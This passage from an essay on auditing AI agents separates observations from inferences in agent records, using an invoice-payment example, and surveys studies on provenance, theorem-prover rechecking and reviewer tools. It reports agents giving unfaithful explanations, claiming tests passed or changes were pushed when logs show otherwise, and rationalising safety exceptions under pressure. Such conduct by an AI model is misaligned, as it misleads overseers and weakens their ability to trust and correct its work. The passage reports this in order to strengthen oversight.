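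But between 5 and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

The sceptic's argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a single record does not establish why the agent reached its conclusion. Many records together still improve predictions of what the agent will do. Mayne and colleagues also argue that researchers need tests like theirs because hint tests reveal less as models improve. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

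### When an adequate reason is enough

A defender of the record could reply that the model's real reason doesn't matter, because an overseer can check a justification wherever it came from, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how someone thought of it. If the registry's reply and the delivery note justify paying Harlow, the company should pay, even if the model was really responding to an email.

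This reply works for the single payment, as long as the overseer checks more than the listed premises. If the bank had said that the account belongs to a private customer (O5) and the model left this out, the listed premises would still look adequate. The overseer needs to know that nothing else the agent found counts against the payment, and the event record is a better source for that than the model's list.

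If overseers accept this reply, they can no longer rely on the recorded reason to predict what the agent will do next. An overseer who believes that the agent pays because of registry entries will expect it to refuse when there is no entry. If urgent emails are the real cause, it may pay anyway. Retraction becomes unreliable for the same reason. When A1 (the registry is right) fails, the software can withdraw I3 (the invoice may be paid), but the email is still in the prompt. The model may then approve the invoice again and cite a different reason.

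Accepting the reply also means giving up on detecting motives that the record omits. An agent that favours Harlow over other suppliers could pay Harlow's invoices at once because the registry confirms the account, and hold back a competitor's because nobody has run a name check yet. Each decision has an adequate justification, and the bias appears only when someone compares them. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes a related change in agents under pressure to finish a task. Their explanations shifted from applying the safety rules to justifying exceptions, but remained fluent and plausible. An overseer who asks only whether each explanation is acceptable could easily miss this.

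### Drawing the conclusion again

A company can avoid relying on the model's account of its reasons by having the conclusion drawn again from the listed premises alone. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, built a system of this kind for logic problems. A language model proposes a series of steps d₁, d₂ and so on. For each step dᵢ it lists a set of supports, Sᵢ, which may contain only the problem's premises, P, and earlier steps:

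Sᵢ ⊆ P ∪ {dⱼ : j < i}

A language model then translates the step and its supports into formal logic, and a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, tries to derive the step from its listed supports and nothing else. The system keeps only the steps that pass:

D⁺ = {dᵢ : Sᵢ ⊢ dᵢ}

A step, written "premises ⊢ conclusion", passes if the prover can derive the conclusion from the premises. In tests of five recent models on three sets of problems, 93% of the proposed steps passed. The prover rejected only 2.8% of the steps that applied a single "if … then" rule, but 21.5% to 28.7% of those that compressed several inferences into one or asserted a paraphrase. On one set of problems, the models' own verdicts were right 91.3% of the time when every step had passed and 65.5% when only some had. An overseer could therefore use the results to decide which conclusions to examine first.

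In the payment example, if the model had left out A1, a prover would reject the step from O1 (the registry's reply) to I1 (the account is Harlow's) until the model added that assumption. This would catch some otherwise invisible omissions, like the missing links that led to unsafe publications with Tether. The software could also find premises that the conclusion doesn't need by removing each premise in turn and running the prover again.

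A step can fail the test even when its reasoning is good. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) applies the same test to steps that people wrote, and notes that a step can fail because the writer forgot to cite a premise or because the translation into logic was wrong. It is therefore better to send a failed step back for completion than to discard it. Wrong translations can also let bad conclusions through. In Canoğlu and Qara's system, most of the wrong answers that the prover introduced came from premises that contradicted each other after translation, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

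Canoğlu and Qara do not assume that passing steps are faithful explanations. The prover shows that I1 follows from O1 and A1, but the model may still have reached I1 because of the email. The company can get around this by making the payment depend on the second derivation instead of the model's original conclusion. The runtime would pay only if the approval followed from the listed premises, so an urgent email without a registry entry could no longer cause a payment. An overseer could then predict which payments will go out without knowing why the model proposes them.

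Most office decisions are too loosely worded for a theorem prover. The runtime could instead give only O1, O3, A1 and A3 to a fresh model call and ask whether the invoice may be paid. The email is not in that prompt, so its tone can't affect the answer. But a language model, unlike a prover, may fill in a missing assumption from its training without listing it. It may also make the same mistakes as the first model, such as overlooking the word "Catering" in "Harlow Catering".

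The email could also affect which premises the model lists. *FindLink* (2026), a system for assessing scientific connections, lists the premises before the model starts to reason, so the model can't choose them to fit a conclusion it has already written. Each premise has a pointer to its source and a label marking it as an observation or the author's claim. The list may still be incomplete. If a model listing premises about account 7731 left out the bank's reply, the second derivation would approve the payment just as the first did. The runtime can reduce this risk by adding every logged result that mentions the account to the list.

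## What overseers can do with the record

An overseer doesn't have time to rederive every conclusion, even with help from a theorem prover or a second model. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing whole runs. Separating observations from inferences helps people like them if it shows which statements most need checking.

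### The argument for separation

The case for separation runs as follows:

1. An overseer can check an observation against the event record without trusting the model.
2. An overseer can check an inference only by examining the step from its premises to its conclusion.
3. When a record mixes the two without labels, an overseer must either trust all of it or recheck all of it.
4. Therefore, separating them lets the overseer leave the observations to software and concentrate on the inferences.

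In the Harlow example, software can match O1 (the registry's reply) and O3 (the delivery note) against the log. A person then has to judge two assumptions, A1 (the registry is right) and A3 (delivery notes are genuine), and the three steps that lead to the payment. If the approval were written as a paragraph, that person would first have to separate the observations from the inferences.

The first premise holds because the runtime, not the agent, writes the event record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final reports with the logs of their tool calls in more than 5,000 real coding sessions. On average, the report covered 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable because reports have to be shorter than logs. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. Claims that match no logged action are more serious. One agent reported "All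 tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. Another said that it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no such command. An overseer with the log can catch both errors quickly. The study also found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan.

The agent's account may add little even for a reader that doesn't get tired, such as a model. In one test in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a model that reconstructed agent runs gave a complete and correct answer in 60 of 64 cases when it had only the tool records, and in 55 when it also had the agent's account.

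Even an event record can contain inferences made by the logging software. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentSight, a tool that links the messages an agent sends its model with events in the operating system, such as a program starting. It matches them by timing and process, so it can link a message to the wrong event even when it has recorded both correctly.

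The second premise raises the objection that an overseer can examine only the premises someone has written down. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the people involved noticed. A label marking the price as an inference would have pointed the others to it. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. A label can't help with an assumption the agent never states, but an overseer can still find some missing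 premises by asking what else must be true for a step to work. This is easier with a list of four premises than with a long transcript.

The third premise is too strong. An overseer can also check a sample, or look closer only when a result seems odd, as several participants in the aquarium study did. This would probably catch an invoice for a hundred times the usual amount, but not a plausible account number that belongs to a stranger. The argument needs only the weaker premise that, without labels, an overseer can't tell where checking would be most useful.

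A well-labelled record may still be too long to read. In a study of *Atlas* (2026), a tool for reviewing the work of research agents, 28 runs of about 84 minutes produced an average of 170 artifacts each, such as retrieved papers. Links between statements reduce the reading, because an overseer can start from one action and read only what that action was based on.

Software can also do a first check of the record. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to divide a task into criteria and look for evidence that the agent had met each one. After one such review, agents built on a model with 4 billion parameters completed the task in 78% of runs, up from 44%. However, the scoring tested only whether the required files existed, not whether their contents were right. The second model's verdict is also an inference, so somebody may have to check it.

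Objections about effort apply more to links and assumptions than to events. Capturing events takes little work. Hutter and Pradel (2026) connected their debugger, AgentStepper, to three coding agents by changing about 40 lines of code in each. Links and assumptions take more work because a model has to write them and somebody has to check them. A company could therefore log events for everything the agent does and require links only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

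The most serious objection is that a tidy record may make people trust conclusions they should doubt. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a model explained its answer, people relied on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. They also became more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. An approval that lists its premises could have the same effect.

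*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) tries to limit this risk by building the record in layers. Ordinary software copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results into the bottom layer. In the layers above, a model groups these entries into steps and adds links such as "supports" and "checked by". The paper warns that these upper layers may be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so reviewers can open the original entries behind any link. It leaves to future work a display that visually distinguishes the copied entries from the model's additions. Without one, a reviewer could easily take the link from O1 to I1 (the account is Harlow's) to be as certain as O1 itself.

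### Four questions about the Harlow payment

Suppose the agent paid Harlow's invoice in March, and in May the registry's operator writes that the entry for account 7731 was wrong. A reviewer at the company opens the record to see what the payment was based on. The reviewer follows the links back from I3 (the invoice may be paid) and gets seven statements in all. The reviewer can read them in a minute and see that only the registry connects the account to Harlow.

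This is only as good as the links, and a log alone can't establish that one statement supports another. In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues suggest that the software mark a link as a candidate when the record shows that content from O1 reached I1 but nobody has judged whether O1 supports I1. A reviewer then knows which links still need reading.

Links can also show how much a claim covers. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a coding agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The agent tested the function, then added a safeguard for missing nodes and tested that separately. In its final message, the agent mentioned one passing test run, but a reviewer could see from the record which behaviour each run had covered. Similarly, if the delivery note covers only half the order, the record should show that "goods received" applies only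 to that half.

To find what else depended on the registry entry, the reviewer can then follow the links forward from A1 to I1 and I3, and to anything else the agent based on them. Suppose that in April the agent added Harlow to a list of suppliers who are paid without further checks because their accounts had been verified. A search for "7731" would miss this decision if its text never mentions the number, but a link from I1 would lead to it. If the operator's message casts doubt on the whole registry, the reviewer can also list every other supplier whose account the agent checked there.

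The reviewer can use that list to decide what to recheck, but not what to reverse, since some of the conclusions may have other support. The list may also be incomplete. *AgentTrails* (2026), which rebuilds dependency graphs from logs, notes that no benchmark with known correct answers exists for judging such graphs. For large payments, the reviewer should therefore also search the raw log for queries to the registry.

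To decide whether the agent made a mistake in March, the reviewer needs to know what the agent believed when it made the payment. That requires the superseded records and the times they changed. If the operator's message had arrived two days before the payment, the agent would have been at fault for not withdrawing its conclusion. The message arrived in May, so the fault lies with the registry or with the company's decision to rely on a single source.

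The links between statements aren't enough to settle this. Wang and colleagues point out that different runs can produce the same links between evidence and conclusions, so the links alone don't show the order of events. The reviewer also needs the prompt that the model received when it approved the payment. If the agent's memory held a correction at the time, the prompt shows whether the retrieval software left it out or the model received it and approved the payment anyway. Even the full prompt doesn't show which of its contents influenced the approval, and the reasons in the record may not be the ones that produced it.

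Finally, the reviewer can look for conclusions that rest on no observation. Software can do this by following the links back from each conclusion and reporting those that never reach an event record. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), which proposes ways to audit research agents, turns the idea into a score:

provenance coverage = claims with a complete path to their sources / all claims

In the payment example, I1, I2 and I3 all have complete paths, so coverage is 3/3. If the agent had also written, without a source, that Harlow allows 30 days for payment, coverage would fall to 3/4 and the software would flag the unsupported claim. That claim may have come from the model's training or from a summary that omitted the source.

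A record can have full coverage and still contain bad reasoning, such as mistaking Harlow Catering for Harlow. *From Fluent to Verifiable* therefore proposes a separate score for whether the sources support the claims, and a third measure, the minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. Assumptions also need their own list, because an inference can count as covered even when one of its premises has no observation under it. I1 counts as covered because O1 has an observation under it, although its other premise, A1, has none.

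### Experiments with reviewers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closest to testing a record like this. In their final study, 12 participants each judged eight answers from a web-browsing agent, half of them wrong. For four answers, participants used a standard log with screenshots. For the other four, the interface added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant part of the log. The counts in this table were calculated from the study's percentages and averages.

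| | Standard log | With requirements, assumptions and links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People recognised wrong answers faster with the new interface, but they missed just as many. Their accuracy rose slightly, entirely because they rejected fewer right answers. They were also more confident when they missed an error, as the objection about tidy records predicts.

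With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand, following the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface displayed a green tick that looked like the result of a check but only repeated the agent's inference. One participant accepted an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. It might be better to show ticks only for statements that software has matched with the log, but this study did not test that.

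An earlier study in the same series compared three summaries of an agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process. Several praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors.

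Other researchers have tested tools that organise an agent's log without listing its assumptions. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 developers 20 minutes to find out what had gone wrong in a failed run, using either a chronological log or a three-layer summary of plans, actions and individual operations. Hutter and Pradel split 12 students and doctoral candidates into two groups, one with AgentStepper and one with plain log files. Zhao and colleagues asked eight people questions about agent runs, using either their own interface or an existing dashboard.

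| Study | Measure | New tool | Ordinary log or dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Failures found per person | 3.67 | 2.25 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Confidence (out of 5) | 4.50 | 3.42 |
| Hutter and Pradel | Median score on questions about a run | 67% | 64% |
| Hutter and Pradel | Bugs identified | 6 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds |
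| Zhao and colleagues | Correct answers | 93% | 80% |

Sheng and colleagues had no list of the true failures, so some of the extra failures that people found may not have been real. Reviewers of the same run agreed more often when they used the summary, but this may be because they had all read the same model-written text.

AgentStepper made almost no difference to how well people understood a run. It helped them find bugs, though the groups for that task had only five and six people. In one of the bugs, a tool reported success without applying a change to the code. The log contained only the tool's message, while AgentStepper also showed what had changed in the files. Reviewers thus benefited from an additional observation rather than a clearer view of the existing ones. Similarly, a payment agent's record could include the bank's statement as well as the payment tool's confirmation.

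Most of Zhao and colleagues' questions were about facts of the run, such as how long a step took or which files the agent produced. Finding a fact is easier than judging whether the agent was right. The difference in accuracy is also partly due to the low score of 50% on the existing dashboard.

The remaining evidence is weaker. Five people answered 21 of 25 questions correctly with *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which draws an agent's run as a graph, but they had all practised with a text-based viewer first. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated the usefulness of passages that supported a model's answers at 4.75 out of 5. But people in the aquarium researchers' final study also liked the interface that left them overconfident, so ratings are a poor guide to accuracy.

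People in a hurry may not use the links at all. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that connects claims about research papers to their evidence. Participants had about twenty minutes for each task, and more than half said that time constraints kept them from using the interface properly. An employee with fifty invoices to approve before lunch would have far less time for each one.

A company can test whether the links help its own reviewers by planting errors, such as a registry reply that names Harlow Catering, in a sample of records and counting how many the reviewers catch with and without the links. It should also measure the reviewers' confidence, because a tool that raises confidence but not accuracy makes oversight worse.

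### Intelligence reports and accident reports

Some institutions already require their staff to separate what they know from what they conclude. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for intelligence reports in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. The current version dates from 2015 and has since been amended. It defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Several of its rules have a close equivalent in the payment example.

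| What analysts should do | In the payment example |
|---|---|
| Distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments | Keep O1 apart from A1 and I1 |
| State assumptions that an argument hinges on or that fill an important gap | Write down A1 |
| Explain what happens to a judgment if an assumption is wrong | Note that I1 and I3 fall without A1 |
| Identify signs that would change a judgment | Watch for a correction from the registry's operator |
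| Explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones | Record when and why the agent withdrew its approval |

The second rule helps keep the record short, since analysts have to list only the assumptions their conclusions depend on. A payment agent could likewise leave out the assumption that the company's clock is right, unless a deadline depends on it.

According to the National Intelligence University, the 9/11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes led Congress to require, in 2004, that agencies evaluate how well their reports express uncertainty. The first version of the directive followed in 2007. It was a reasonable response, but its existence is no evidence that it works. ODNI requires agencies to review their reports against the standards, but such reviews mainly measure whether analysts comply, and an analyst could label every assumption correctly and still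 reach the wrong conclusion.

Aircraft accident reports have a similar structure. The International Civil Aviation Organization's standard format has separate parts for factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. A reader who disagrees with the investigators about the cause can therefore start from the same facts. US law relies on this separation in civil suits for damages, where the parties may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause as evidence but may use its investigators' factual reports.

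Long use of these formats proves that professionals can keep to them, but not that the formats make their conclusions more accurate. Accident investigators are independent of the airline and have months to write, whereas an agent's model would label its own work within seconds. But a runtime can automatically compare an agent's supposed observation with the log, while readers have to trust an intelligence analyst's label.

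### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk and monitor the system once it is in use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the logs must include, among other things, the time of each use and the input data that led to a match. Other articles require the companies that build and use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

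The Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is used, for example, to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would normally not be high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company has to check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to its system.

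An event log would probably satisfy Article 12 on its own if it is detailed enough to trace risks. The article requires a record of events and does not mention premises or reasons. But under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions that significantly affect them. If an agent rejects a job applicant, a log of its tool calls does not show which results counted against the applicant. The Act does not require a dependency record, but a company with a reliable one could give that explanation more easily.

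The six-month minimum is also short for agents with long-term memory. If a company deleted its logs in September, the agent could still rely the following spring on its March conclusion that Harlow's account was verified, but nobody could look up what the registry had returned. A company should keep the event record behind a conclusion for at least as long as the agent can use that conclusion.
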